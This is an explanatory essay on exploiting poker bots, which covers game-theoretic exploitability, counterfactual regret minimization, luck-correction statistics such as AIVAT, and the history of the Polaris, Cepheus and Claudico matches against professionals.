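# Can strong players still exploit game-playing bots, and will that soon end?

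## The dispute, and what "exploitable" means

Game-playing bots are computer programs that play against people or other programs. Researchers and companies have built them for chess, checkers, Go, poker and real-time strategy games, and people have looked for ways to beat them ever since. Some try to play better than the bot. Others try to exploit it, which means learning its habits, such as a bet it makes too often or a position it misjudges, and repeatedly steering the game toward them. In poker, where such habits lose money, people have long argued about whether strong players can still exploit bots and how much longer they will be able to.

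Most of the poker argument concerns Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, the dealer turns up shared cards in stages, and the players bet in rounds along the way. Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes, while no-limit hold'em lets a player bet any amount up to all of their chips. Heads-up poker has only two players.

### Thirty years of forecasts

In May 2006, *The poker machine* (Harford, 2006) reported on a small championship for poker programs held in Las Vegas the year before. At the end of the event, the professional Phil Laak beat both the winning program and one from the University of Alberta, then home to the leading research group. Darse Billings, the strongest poker player in that group, was unbothered: "I believe that bots will eventually play better than all human beings." He thought anyone would one day be able to download a free program that would outplay the world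 champion. Andy Bloch, a tournament player trained in game theory, went further and expected two-player hold'em to be solved soon, so that every decision would have a known correct answer.

Three days later, Wright (2006) replied sceptically in *Poker Robots?*, citing a 1978 forecast by Doyle Brunson, one of the most famous players of the twentieth century. Brunson wrote that no computer would ever play world-class poker, because poker is "a people game". He thought a computer could manage the mathematics but could not sit down with strangers and make profitable decisions based on their psychology.

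The following summer Laak and a partner, Ali Eslami, narrowly beat Alberta's program Polaris at heads-up limit hold'em. Markoff (2007), in *In Poker Match Against a Machine, Humans Are Better Bluffers*, wrote that humans could still win but that computers "may soon dominate". Econlib (2007) relayed a report that Polaris might be unbeatable at this form of poker within months, and quoted Laak as saying the job was "so close to done it's not even funny". A reader commenting on the post doubted that any program could be without a weakness, and wondered whether a player might find one by deliberately changing styles mid-match.

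However, Billings, by then a consultant to two large poker sites, said the large majority of the bots people met online were "very bad", according to a newspaper report reproduced in Stop Predatory Gambling's *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (2012).

In the spring of 2011, players and programmers on an internet forum were having nearly the same argument that people have today. One player held that bots won only at heads-up limit poker, that no bot could play no-limit at a professional standard, and that the best humans were far better than the best programs. A second player stated as fact that nobody saw computers beating top professionals. A programmer objected that this proved little unless top professionals often played computers, and asked whether they did. Nobody produced a match record. The player most certain of human superiority also said he would be surprised if bots had not passed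 humans within five years.

So one person held both sides of the supposed dispute without contradicting himself, because "strong players can exploit bots" describes the present and "that will soon end" is a forecast.

### The two arguments, written out

People rarely state either argument in full. The case for the strong player needs something like these premises:

1. A bot's way of playing stays the same, or changes slowly, over the course of a match.
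2. Full-size games are too large for anyone to compute perfect play, so the bot's way of playing contains errors.
3. Against a player with errors there is some way of playing that wins on average.
4. Strong players can find that way of playing from the hands they see, and can profit from it before the bot or its makers correct the error.
5. Therefore strong players can beat the bot.

The case that such weaknesses are temporary runs as follows:

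1. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average.
2. Programs can compute approximations to it, and the approximations improve with better methods and more computing power.
3. Methods and computing power keep improving, and makers repair the errors that opponents expose.
4. The errors that remain will soon be too small, or too hard to find, for anyone to profit from them.
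5. Therefore bots will soon be unexploitable.

The human case depends on its fourth premise. The first three show only that a winning method exists, and a method can exist without any person being able to discover it in a few thousand hands. CITP's *Online Poker and Unenforceable Rules* makes the opposing case that bot technology will only advance, so bots will eventually outplay people even if they do not yet. That is reasonable, but it does not show that bots will become unexploitable, because a bot can outplay every living person and still make errors that a long computer search would find. The word "anyone" in the fourth premise of the second argument obscures the same distinction between outplaying people and being unexploitable.

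The second argument is also limited because its opening premise is about two-player games, and the guarantee fails with more players.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In game theory, a *strategy* is a complete rule for play that gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player could face. The *best response* to a fixed strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's average result is the same in every equilibrium, and this result is called the *value* of the game for that player.

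The *exploitability* of a strategy is what a best-responding opponent wins on average, beyond what the game guarantees that opponent anyway. In the notation of Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, slightly simplified:

exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(τ, σ) − v

Here σ is the bot's strategy, τ is any strategy the opponent could use, u(τ, σ) is the opponent's average winnings with τ against σ, and v is the value of the game for the opponent. Subtracting v matters in games where one seat is better than the other, because a player in the better seat can win even if the other player makes no errors.

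An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. The opponent gets exactly v in equilibrium, so if some other strategy won more than v against the equilibrium strategy, the opponent would gain by switching to it, which the definition of equilibrium rules out.

Rock-paper-scissors is an example of the arithmetic. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the value of the game is zero. Suppose a bot plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

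- An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in 50% of games, loses to scissors in 25% and ties the rest, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game.
- An opponent who always plays rock wins 25% and loses 25%, for an average of zero.
- An opponent who always plays scissors wins 25% and loses 50%, for an average of −0.25.

Any other strategy mixes these, so its average result falls between theirs. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the bot's exploitability is 0.25 per game. A bot that plays each move a third of the time wins as often as it loses against every opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

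If the rock-heavy bot enters a tournament where every other entrant plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, it beats them all, by an average of 0.0625 per game. Its exploitability is still 0.25. Beating every opponent in a given field, however many times, doesn't show that no opponent could beat the program. A reader of Econlib's post made a related point about poker professionals in 2007, suggesting that, as in rock-paper-scissors, a strategy that is good against the best players may do less well against the next tier down.

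A bot with zero exploitability can miss chances to profit from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform bot never loses on average, but it never wins on average either, even against an opponent who plays rock every time. Science News' *The ultimate poker face* used this game to explain why, before Polaris's rematch, Alberta's researchers wanted it to do more than approximate an equilibrium. An equilibrium player gives up less in poker, because many mistakes lose money to it even when it makes no effort to punish them. But against a fixed and flawed opponent, it can still give up much of what a best response would win. Howard Lederer, a leading professional whom Harford interviewed, said there were too many weak players around for game theory to be a professional's main asset.

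Exploiting an opponent also carries risk. A player who always plays paper wins 0.25 per game from the rock-heavy bot, but loses a full point per game to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. A more cautious exploiter could play paper 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, which wins only 0.025 per game from the bot but risks losing at most 0.1. In this game, gain and risk shrink in the same proportion, but in poker the trade-off can be much better. Li and Huang computed it for Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with two betting rounds that researchers use because a computer can solve it exactly. Against one flawed opponent, a compromise strategy captured 46% of the available gain while being only 6% as exploitable as the full best response. A careful player or bot can therefore exploit an opponent's habit and still keep some protection.

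### Four claims that people run together

"The bot is exploitable" can mean any of the following, and each needs different evidence.

1. The bot loses to strong humans.
2. Humans can find a method that beats the bot, and can repeat it.
3. A program trained for the purpose can find such a method.
4. Some strategy would beat the bot, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

A match can settle whether the bot loses to strong humans if the match is long enough for skill to show through luck, and if the humans are strong and have a reason to try. The programmer made this point in 2011. If professionals seldom play a bot, a lack of bot wins is as uninformative as a lack of human wins.

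Humans can win a match without having found a method for beating the bot. In the 2007 contest, Markoff reports, the second round went so badly for the humans that Eslami said Polaris was beating him "like a drum". They recovered after the Alberta team replaced the program with a version meant to adapt and learn, and the change backfired. The loss may reflect badly on the makers' judgement, but it is poor evidence that the two professionals had worked out a weakness. Better evidence would be for the players to describe their method, win with it again against the same version of the program, and ideally teach it to somebody else who then also wins. Exploitability belongs to a fixed strategy, so if a method stops working after the makers change the program, it still exploited the earlier version, and the change fixed that weakness.

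Testing how well a trained program can exploit a bot is easier in one respect, because the program can play millions of games against a frozen copy of the bot. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method. It uses search and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to find an approximate best response to the bot being tested. In small games, where the true answer is known, the estimates converged to it. In large games, the method learned to beat both weak and strong programs. The amount such an adversary wins is a lower bound on exploitability, so the true figure may be higher. If the adversary wins nothing, the bot may still be exploitable, since a better adversary might succeed.

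Whether any strategy would beat a bot is a mathematical question. Answering it exactly means computing the best response, which requires a pass through every situation the game can produce, and Timbers and colleagues note that this is out of reach for large games. Finding one winning strategy is enough to show that the bot can be beaten, but showing that no such strategy exists takes the full calculation or a proof. Match results can be a very poor guide to how much a best response would win. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) found that bots which had placed second and third in that year's main computer competition were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

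The two sides of the old argument tend to pick whichever claim suits them. People who say bots are still exploitable can always rely on the theoretical claim, which is almost certainly true of any program for a game too big to solve. Those who say the problem is over can cite the lack of human victories, which is mainly evidence about the first claim.

"Soon" is similarly unclear. Billings said "eventually", so no event could have proved him wrong. Bloch's "soon" had no year attached. A single convincing match could have refuted Brunson's "never". The five-year forecast of 2011 is the most useful because it expired in the spring of 2016 and anyone could check it. Four professionals were still beating a leading no-limit program, Claudico, in 2015, and the match that seriously tested the forecast came in 2017, after the deadline. But "passed humans" is a claim about matches and doesn't cover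 exploitability. A testable version of "soon unexploitable" would name the game, the number of players, the kind of opponent, the size of edge that counts as negligible and the year.

### Win rates, luck and the number of hands

Poker players count winnings in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals usually quote big blinds won per hundred hands (bb/100), while researchers often prefer thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that a commercial program, GTO Wizard AI, beat an older competition winner, Slumbot, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. *PokerSkill* (2026) lists what appears to be the same result from Slumbot's side, as −194 mbb/hand.

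*GTO Wizard Benchmark* puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100. A heads-up player who folded every hand would lose 75 bb/100, because players alternate between posting half a big blind and a whole one. Slumbot's loss is nearly four times a strong professional's usual win rate, but far smaller than the loss from folding every hand.

These margins are tiny next to the swings of a single hand, in which a no-limit player can win or lose a hundred big blinds or more. The usual measure of such swings is the standard deviation, the typical distance of one hand's result from the average. Suppose that it is 10 big blinds per hand. After n hands, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is 10 divided by the square root of n. By the common statistical convention, a result counts as distinguishable from zero when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An edge of 5 bb/100 is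 0.05 big blinds per hand, so the requirement is

1.96 × 10 / √n = 0.05, which gives n = (19.6 / 0.05)² = 392² ≈ 154,000 hands.

Even 154,000 hands would give a player whose true edge is exactly 5 bb/100 only about a 50% chance of a clear result, because luck is as likely to push the measured result below the true edge as above it. An 80% chance takes about 314,000 hands. Both figures also assume swings on the low side. *PokerSkill* gives a standard error of 41 mbb/hand for Slumbot's loss, which over 150,000 hands implies a standard deviation of about 16 big blinds.

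People cannot play this much poker for an experiment. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 match against Claudico, in which four professionals each played for dozens of hours over seven days to complete 80,000 hands. They won by more than 9 bb/100, a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance because, by the formula, a standard deviation of 13 big blinds gives a margin of error of 9 bb/100 after 80,000 hands. A claimed win over a bot after an evening or a week of play therefore mostly reflects luck in the cards.

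Organisers can remove some of the luck by dealing each hand twice. In the Polaris match, the two professionals sat in separate rooms, and the cards that went to the human in one room went to the computer in the other, so a run of good cards helped both sides equally. The rules also scored small differences as a draw, and the first round ended that way. Duplicate dealing doesn't remove the luck in the players' own choices, though. Good poker requires randomised decisions, and a bluff that runs into a strong hand loses money even if the player is bluffing at the correct frequency.

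Burch and colleagues designed a statistical method, AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), to correct for both kinds of luck. It starts from a rough estimate of what each situation in the game is worth. Whenever chance enters a hand, AIVAT takes the average estimate over the possible outcomes, subtracts the estimate for the outcome that occurred, and adds the difference to the bot's result. Suppose the bot's position is estimated at +12 big blinds if the last card is a heart, which happens one time in five, and at −3 otherwise. The average is zero, so AIVAT subtracts 12 from the bot's result for that hand if the heart comes and adds 3 if it does not. Over many hands these corrections cancel out, since a fifth of −12 and four fifths of +3 sum to zero. Bad estimates remove less of the luck, but the corrections still cancel because the same estimates appear on both sides of the subtraction.

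The same trick works on the bot's own decisions. A bot's makers know how often it bluffs in each situation, so AIVAT can treat a bluff as another chance event and correct for it. The opponent cannot see the bot's cards, so given the same public actions, they would have played the same way whichever cards the bot held. AIVAT can therefore replace the result of the bot's actual hand with an average over all the hands it might have held, weighted by how likely each was given the bot's known strategy.

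Burch and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, so it equals the true average in the long run and no player can look better by adapting their play to the method. In a million simulated hands of heads-up no-limit, it cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds to about 4. That lowers the number of hands needed to detect an edge of 5 bb/100 from roughly 259,000 to 25,000. Correcting for the cards alone, without knowledge of the bot's strategy, cut the standard deviation by only 18%. An outsider testing a commercial bot can usually correct only for the cards, because the probabilities behind the bot's decisions are private.

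The proof requires the analyst to choose the estimates of worth without looking at the results. Breaking this condition, deliberately or by accident, can make the luck-adjusted results badly wrong. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, broke it on purpose, using 10,000 published hands from a match between human professionals and Pluribus, a six-player bot. When they tuned the estimates afterward to make the luck-adjusted results look as steady as possible, every player appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand. Poker players consider 100 immense, and the players cannot all win in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Depending on the tuning, the same hands also yielded overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had lost or that it had won. Kim and Sandholm say the original Pluribus analysis was correct,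 and they advise fixing the estimates before the first hand of the evaluation.

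## Heads-up limit hold'em: a weakness measured and almost removed

Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Between 2007 and 2015 the University of Alberta's programs for it went from a narrow loss against two professionals to almost perfect play. During that period, researchers learned to calculate exactly how exploitable each program was, so we can compare the match results with the actual size of the weakness.

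### Polaris against professionals

In July 2007, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played Polaris over four sessions of about 500 duplicate hands each. A side had to finish more than 25 big blinds ahead to win a session. The humans drew the first, lost the second and won the last two, according to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*. They finished 39.5 big blinds ($395) ahead over 3,990 hands, or about 10 mbb/hand. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) puts the standard deviation of a duplicate hand between strong players at about 1,800 mbb. The standard error of the match result was therefore about 40 mbb/hand, four times the humans' margin.

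The players looked for weaknesses in Polaris. *Laak, Eslami conquer pokerbot* (Polson, 2007) reports that in the last session Eslami told the audience he sensed a slight vulnerability in how the program handled hands with a king and a low card, and that he was pushing it harder than usual. He had also stopped bluffing with small connected cards, which did not work against the program. He won $460 in that session and Laak won $110.

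Johanson, who worked on Polaris, later reanalyzed the match hand by hand, using the program's known strategy to remove much of the luck from the results. After this correction, Polaris was ahead in all four sessions, by 32 to 65 mbb/hand, and its lead was statistically significant in three of them. In the session where Eslami described the weakness, Polaris led him by 53 mbb/hand, so if the weakness existed, he probably wasn't making money from it. The correction also weakens the case that switching to an adaptive version in the third session was a mistake. Polaris lost $820 in that session, but after correction it had a small lead that could not be distinguished from zero.

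After the match, Route Fifty (2007) reported that computer scientists expected a machine to win within a decade. Polaris won in 2008, in a rematch against seven players from the training site StoxPoker, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely regarded as the world's best at this game. Polaris now had five strategies. One approximated an equilibrium, and the researchers had made the other four more aggressive by solving versions of the game with altered payoffs, such as one in which the winner of a hand collected 7% extra. During a match, Polaris estimated which strategy would do best against the opponent's recent play and switched to it. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, called this "an element of learning" in Harris (2008), *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*. Harris adds that the switching made it harder for the humans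 to compare notes between sessions.

Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one. The amounts in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a win of 195 big blinds for Polaris over 6,000 hands, or 32.5 mbb/hand, which is again about one standard error. Johanson could correct five of the six matches for luck, and Polaris was ahead in four of them, significantly in three. Bowling told Ho, in *U of A computer wins poker competition*, that there was "no question" his program was playing at the level of the best humans. The corrected results support him, but nobody in 2008 could calculate how much a best response would have won from Polaris.

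### How counterfactual regret minimization works

The Alberta group computed Polaris's strategies before the match using counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007). The calculation used self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Harris mistakenly described it as a way for Polaris to learn from hands it had lost to the humans.

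Regret is the difference between what another action would have earned and what the player earned, with everyone else's choices unchanged. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses rock against paper loses 1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player then chooses the next move at random in proportion to these regrets, playing paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. Always picking the move with the largest regret would make the player predictable.

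A poker player must treat situations alike if they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Such a group of situations is an *information set*, or decision point. CFR keeps a running total of regret for each action at each decision point, because keeping one for every complete strategy would be impractical. Leduc hold'em, the toy game mentioned earlier, has only 288 decision points but more than 10^86 complete strategies, even without randomised choices. Zinkevich and colleagues' central result is that driving down regret separately at each decision point also drives down the regret of the whole strategy.

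Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. *Game Theory 14. Poker*, by Nebel and Mattmüller, gives the rules. The deck has three cards (jack, queen and king), each player gets one, and both put in one chip. The first player may bet one chip or check. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player may also check, which ends the hand, or bet, in which case the first player calls or folds.

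Suppose the first player holds the jack, which loses every showdown, so any bet is a bluff. The table shows that player's opening decision over three rounds of CFR, with all values in chips.

| Round | Chance of betting | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
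| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

In round 1, both players choose every action at random. A bet wins one chip when the opponent folds and loses two when the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. Checking averages −1.25, partly because the player sometimes calls a later bet with a hopeless card. An even mix averages −0.875, so betting would have done 0.375 better and checking 0.375 worse. The player chooses only actions for which the total of these differences is positive, so in round 2 the player always bets.

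The opponent's strategy has changed too. Calling with a queen or king did better than folding in round 1, so the opponent now always calls with those cards, and the player loses two chips by betting with the jack. The player loses only one by checking, having stopped calling with the jack. The total for checking therefore rises by 1, to 0.625, while the total for betting stays at 0.375. The new chance of betting is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.625) = 37.5%.

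In round 3 the values are the same, and the mix earns −1.375. The total for betting falls to −0.25 and the total for checking rises to 1, so in round 4 the player never bets the jack. Over the four rounds, the player has gone from bluffing half the time to always, then to 37.5% of the time, then to never. Once the bluffs stop, calling with a queen loses money, so the opponent eventually starts folding it, and bluffing becomes profitable again.

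In general, if R⁺(I, a) is the total regret for action a at decision point I, with negative totals counted as zero, then

chance of a at I in the next round = R⁺(I, a) / sum of R⁺(I, b) over all actions b

If no total is positive, the player picks evenly among the actions. The full algorithm also weights each new regret by a "counterfactual" probability, which is the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision point if the player were trying to reach it. This weight doesn't affect the table, because the chance of being dealt a jack never changes. It matters when the opponent holds a queen and faces a bet, because the right response depends on how often the bet comes from a jack and how often from a king.

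Each round's strategy keeps swinging, but the average over all rounds settles down because regret matching makes total regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero. Suppose regret per round has fallen to ε for both players, and the first player has averaged u chips per hand. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than u + ε against the second player's average strategy, and no fixed strategy for the second player would have held the first player's average strategy below u − ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching away from the average strategies, so these approach an equilibrium as ε approaches zero. In Kuhn poker's equilibria, the first player bluffs with the jack at most a third of the time.

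### Measuring the weakness exactly

CFR let Zinkevich and colleagues solve games with 10^12 states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. Full limit hold'em was still far too big, so programmers solved an *abstraction*, a smaller version of the game that treats similar hands as identical, and used its solution in the real game. Experiments on toy games had shown that a finer abstraction could make a bot much more exploitable, although programmers hoped it would do the opposite.

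To check, they needed to calculate a best response in the full game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, count 9.17 × 10^17 states, which a computer would need ten years to visit even at three billion a second. They made the calculation practical in four ways:

- A best-responding opponent has to know how likely the bot is to hold each possible hand. Since the bot cannot see the opponent's cards, these probabilities are the same whatever the opponent holds. The program works them out once and reuses them for up to 1,326 opposing hands.
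- At the end of a hand, only the ranking of the two hands matters. Sorting the hands by strength avoids comparing every possible pair and made this step 7.7 times faster.
- Many deals differ only in their suits. Treating these as one deal made the tree of public cards and bets 21.5 times smaller.
- The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts, which many processors can handle at once.

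The whole calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

Johanson and colleagues found that the five strategies Polaris had used to beat professionals in 2008 were exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/hand. Polaris switched among the five, so no single figure describes the whole program. An opponent who knew any one of the strategies completely could have beaten it at more than four times a strong professional's usual rate of about 50 mbb/hand. The humans in 2007 and 2008 came nowhere near that rate. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that any opponent could win the full amount without knowing a bot's complete strategy in advance.

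Results between programs were just as uninformative about exploitability. In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat Hyperborean by only 3 mbb/hand, but Rockhopper was the more exploitable of the two, at 300 mbb/hand to Hyperborean's 135.

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) later measured a longer series of Alberta's programs. They also played each one against Cepheus, their nearly perfect program, over a million duplicate hands. The figures below are in mbb/hand, and the match losses have margins of error of about 3.

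| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008, equilibrium component | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

The group built Hyperborean 2009 with a technique that allowed a much finer abstraction but gave no guarantee about exploitability. The bot played better than its predecessors but was far easier to exploit, which researchers could miss before they could calculate exploitability exactly.

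Exploitability had already fallen by more than half between 2007 and 2010, before anyone could measure it, so faster computers and better abstractions deserve some credit for later progress. But the measurement changed what the researchers worked on. Johanson and colleagues found that running CFR for longer on an abstraction could make a bot worse in the real game, even as it kept improving in the abstraction. The 2012 program used its predecessor's abstraction, but a new algorithm searched it for the strategy that was least exploitable in the full game. This cut exploitability by almost two thirds with no detectable improvement in play against Cepheus, so the researchers would not have seen the progress in a tournament.

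Johanson writes that, at the observed rate of improvement, exploitability would not reach 1 mbb/hand until the abstraction was as large as the real game. The group then tried a method that used no abstraction and less memory, but it needed too much computation.

### Cepheus and the lifetime of play

Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland, found the solution. His version of the algorithm, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. In ordinary CFR, the player doesn't retry an action with a total of −0.25, like betting the jack above, until the total rises above zero. In CFR+, the player retries it as soon as it proves useful. CFR+ also updates the whole game in every round, while most versions of CFR update a sample. It came much closer to equilibrium for the same amount of computation, although Johanson notes that the group had only an intuition for why.

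Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after removing those that differ only by symmetry. That is about 50,000 times as many as the largest abstraction behind Polaris in 2008. Storing a strategy and regret totals for all of them would have taken hundreds of terabytes, so Tammelin designed a compression method that reduced this to 11 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on 200 computers with 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, completing 1,579 rounds and using 900 core-years of computation. They also computed the average strategy but kept the final one because it was less exploitable.

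The result, Cepheus, is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/hand. With a $10 big blind and 200 hands an hour, an opponent who exploited it perfectly would win about $2 an hour on average. The calculation also put the dealer's advantage at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand, so two perfect players break even on average only if they take turns dealing.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is *weakly solved* when someone has found a strategy that secures at least the game's value from the opening position, even if the strategy is not the best play in positions that perfect players would never reach. "Essentially" means that the strategy is an approximation, but so close that a person could not reliably distinguish it from an exact solution in a lifetime of play.

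To quantify this, the researchers imagine a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, using the best response to the bot without error. The result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. To conclude with 95% confidence that the person is ahead, their lead must be at least 1.64 standard errors.

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand, or 1.05 mbb/hand

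An opponent with an edge of exactly this size would still have a 5% chance of finishing a lifetime behind. The paper rounds the threshold to 1 mbb/hand, and Cepheus's exploitability is just below that. By the same arithmetic, a perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus over an average lifetime but still have a 6% chance of ending up behind.

These assumptions favor the human in one way, because no real player could know the best response and play it without error. But the test covers only one person looking at raw winnings. Pooling ten such lifetimes would make the edge clear, as would having a computer play billions of hands. Cepheus therefore still has a weakness, but it is too small for a person to make a living from or even notice.

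In 2006 Andy Bloch predicted that two-player hold'em would soon be solved, and the limit game was solved about nine years later. The computer scientists Koller and Pfeffer had been too pessimistic in 1997, when they wrote of full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve it.

### Winning the most from weak players

Howard Lederer objected that relying on game theory means winning less than possible from weak opponents. Cepheus, for example, won 22 mbb/hand from the equilibrium component of Polaris 2008, less than a tenth of the 235 mbb/hand a best response would have won. One event in the 2010 competition ranked programs by their total winnings against all the others. Its winner, PULPO, was exploitable for 399 mbb/hand because its makers had accepted that weakness in return for better results against poor opponents.

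Cepheus still wins plenty from ordinary players. Bowling and colleagues put it on a website where anyone could play it and inspect its strategy, and over two years it won about 170 mbb/hand across 3.6 million hands. Most visitors quit before finishing a single 100-hand match, so the team looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked these players on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for skilled ones. Cepheus won 225 mbb/hand from the bottom fifth and 87 from the top fifth. The number of professionals among these players is unknown, but 87 is well above the 50 that professionals aim for.

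The objection is therefore right about profit, but it does not support the claim that strong players can beat the bot. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm tried to combine the two goals by starting from an equilibrium strategy and adjusting it to the opponent's observed habits. However, a bot that adapts this way can become exploitable again.

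### Why the weakness could be closed here

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unbeatable strategy is guaranteed to exist. Fixed bets and a cap on raises leave at most three choices at each decision: fold, call or raise. This kept the full game just small enough to store on a large cluster without abstraction. The researchers used the exact best-response calculation to check whether each new method brought them closer to an unbeatable strategy, and to confirm the final result without relying on matches.

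Even with these advantages, it took more than six years to get from the first win over professionals to a nearly unexploitable program. During that time, people could not reliably beat the best bots, even though the bots still had large weaknesses. Two-player no-limit hold'em has the same guarantee, but with the chip stacks used in competitions it has about 10^161 decision points, which was too many to compute either the full solution or the exact best response.

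## No-limit competition bots: level with each other, far from unexploitable

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is far larger than the limit game because players may bet any whole number of chips. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which research groups and independent programmers enter bots against each other, added a no-limit event in 2007. Johanson (2013) counted the decision points in its games in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*. In 2009, when each player started a hand with $400 and the big blind was $2, the game had 1.4 × 10^48 decision points, compared with 3.2 × 10^14 for limit hold'em. A year later the competitors raised the stacks to $20,000 and the big blind to $100. A stack was still worth 200 big blinds, but players could divide it much more finely, and the number of decision points rose to 6.4 × 10^161.

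Solving this game with standard CFR would take about 10^138 yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes), while Cepheus needed 11 terabytes. But most of the extra decisions hardly matter. Johanson doubted that a bot gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stacks are $20,000. Bot makers therefore hoped they could discard nearly all of the game and still play the rest well.

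### Solving a small game and translating into it

The most successful no-limit bots of the time were all built like the earlier limit bots, by solving a smaller version of the game in which similar hands were grouped together. For no-limit, their makers also restricted this smaller game to a few bet sizes. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes how this worked in Claudico, which Ganzfried built with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University.

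Claudico treated every starting hand as distinct before the first shared cards. For the later rounds, an algorithm grouped the possible flops (the first three shared cards), then grouped the private hands separately within each group of flops. The developers chose the bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot in some situations up to all-in (betting every remaining chip). These simplifications reduced the game from 10^165 states to about 10^14. CFR then ran for several months on 961 processor cores.

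Opponents don't have to stick to the bot's bet sizes, so the bot also needs a rule for bets that are missing from its small game. Claudico treated such a bet as one of the two nearest sizes and chose between them at random. If the opponent bets a fraction x of the pot, and the nearest sizes are A below and B above, then

chance of treating the bet as A = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the opponent bets 75, and the small game contains only bets of half the pot and the full pot. The formula gives 0.25 × 1.5 / (0.5 × 1.75) ≈ 43%, so 43% of the time the bot treats the bet as 50 chips, and otherwise as 100. After the bot calls, the real pot is 250, but the bot plays on with a strategy computed for a pot of 200 or 300. The error can grow with each later bet.

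Better formulas don't remove the problem. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes this randomised rule as the least exploitable known way to answer an unplanned bet without computing anything during play. Any small game that a computer can solve leaves gaps between its bet sizes, and an opponent can deliberately bet amounts that fall in those gaps.

### Claudico against four professionals

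In April and May 2015, Claudico played Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, four specialists informally ranked in the world's top ten. Each played 20,000 hands, with duplicate dealing. They shared a $100,000 prize fund, with larger shares for larger winnings, so each had a reason to try. They had also been able to watch Tartanian7, Claudico's predecessor and the winner of the 2014 competition.

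*Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) reports that Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. With a big blind of 100 chips, the four players' combined profit of 732,713 chips was 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Li alone won about 26 bb/100.

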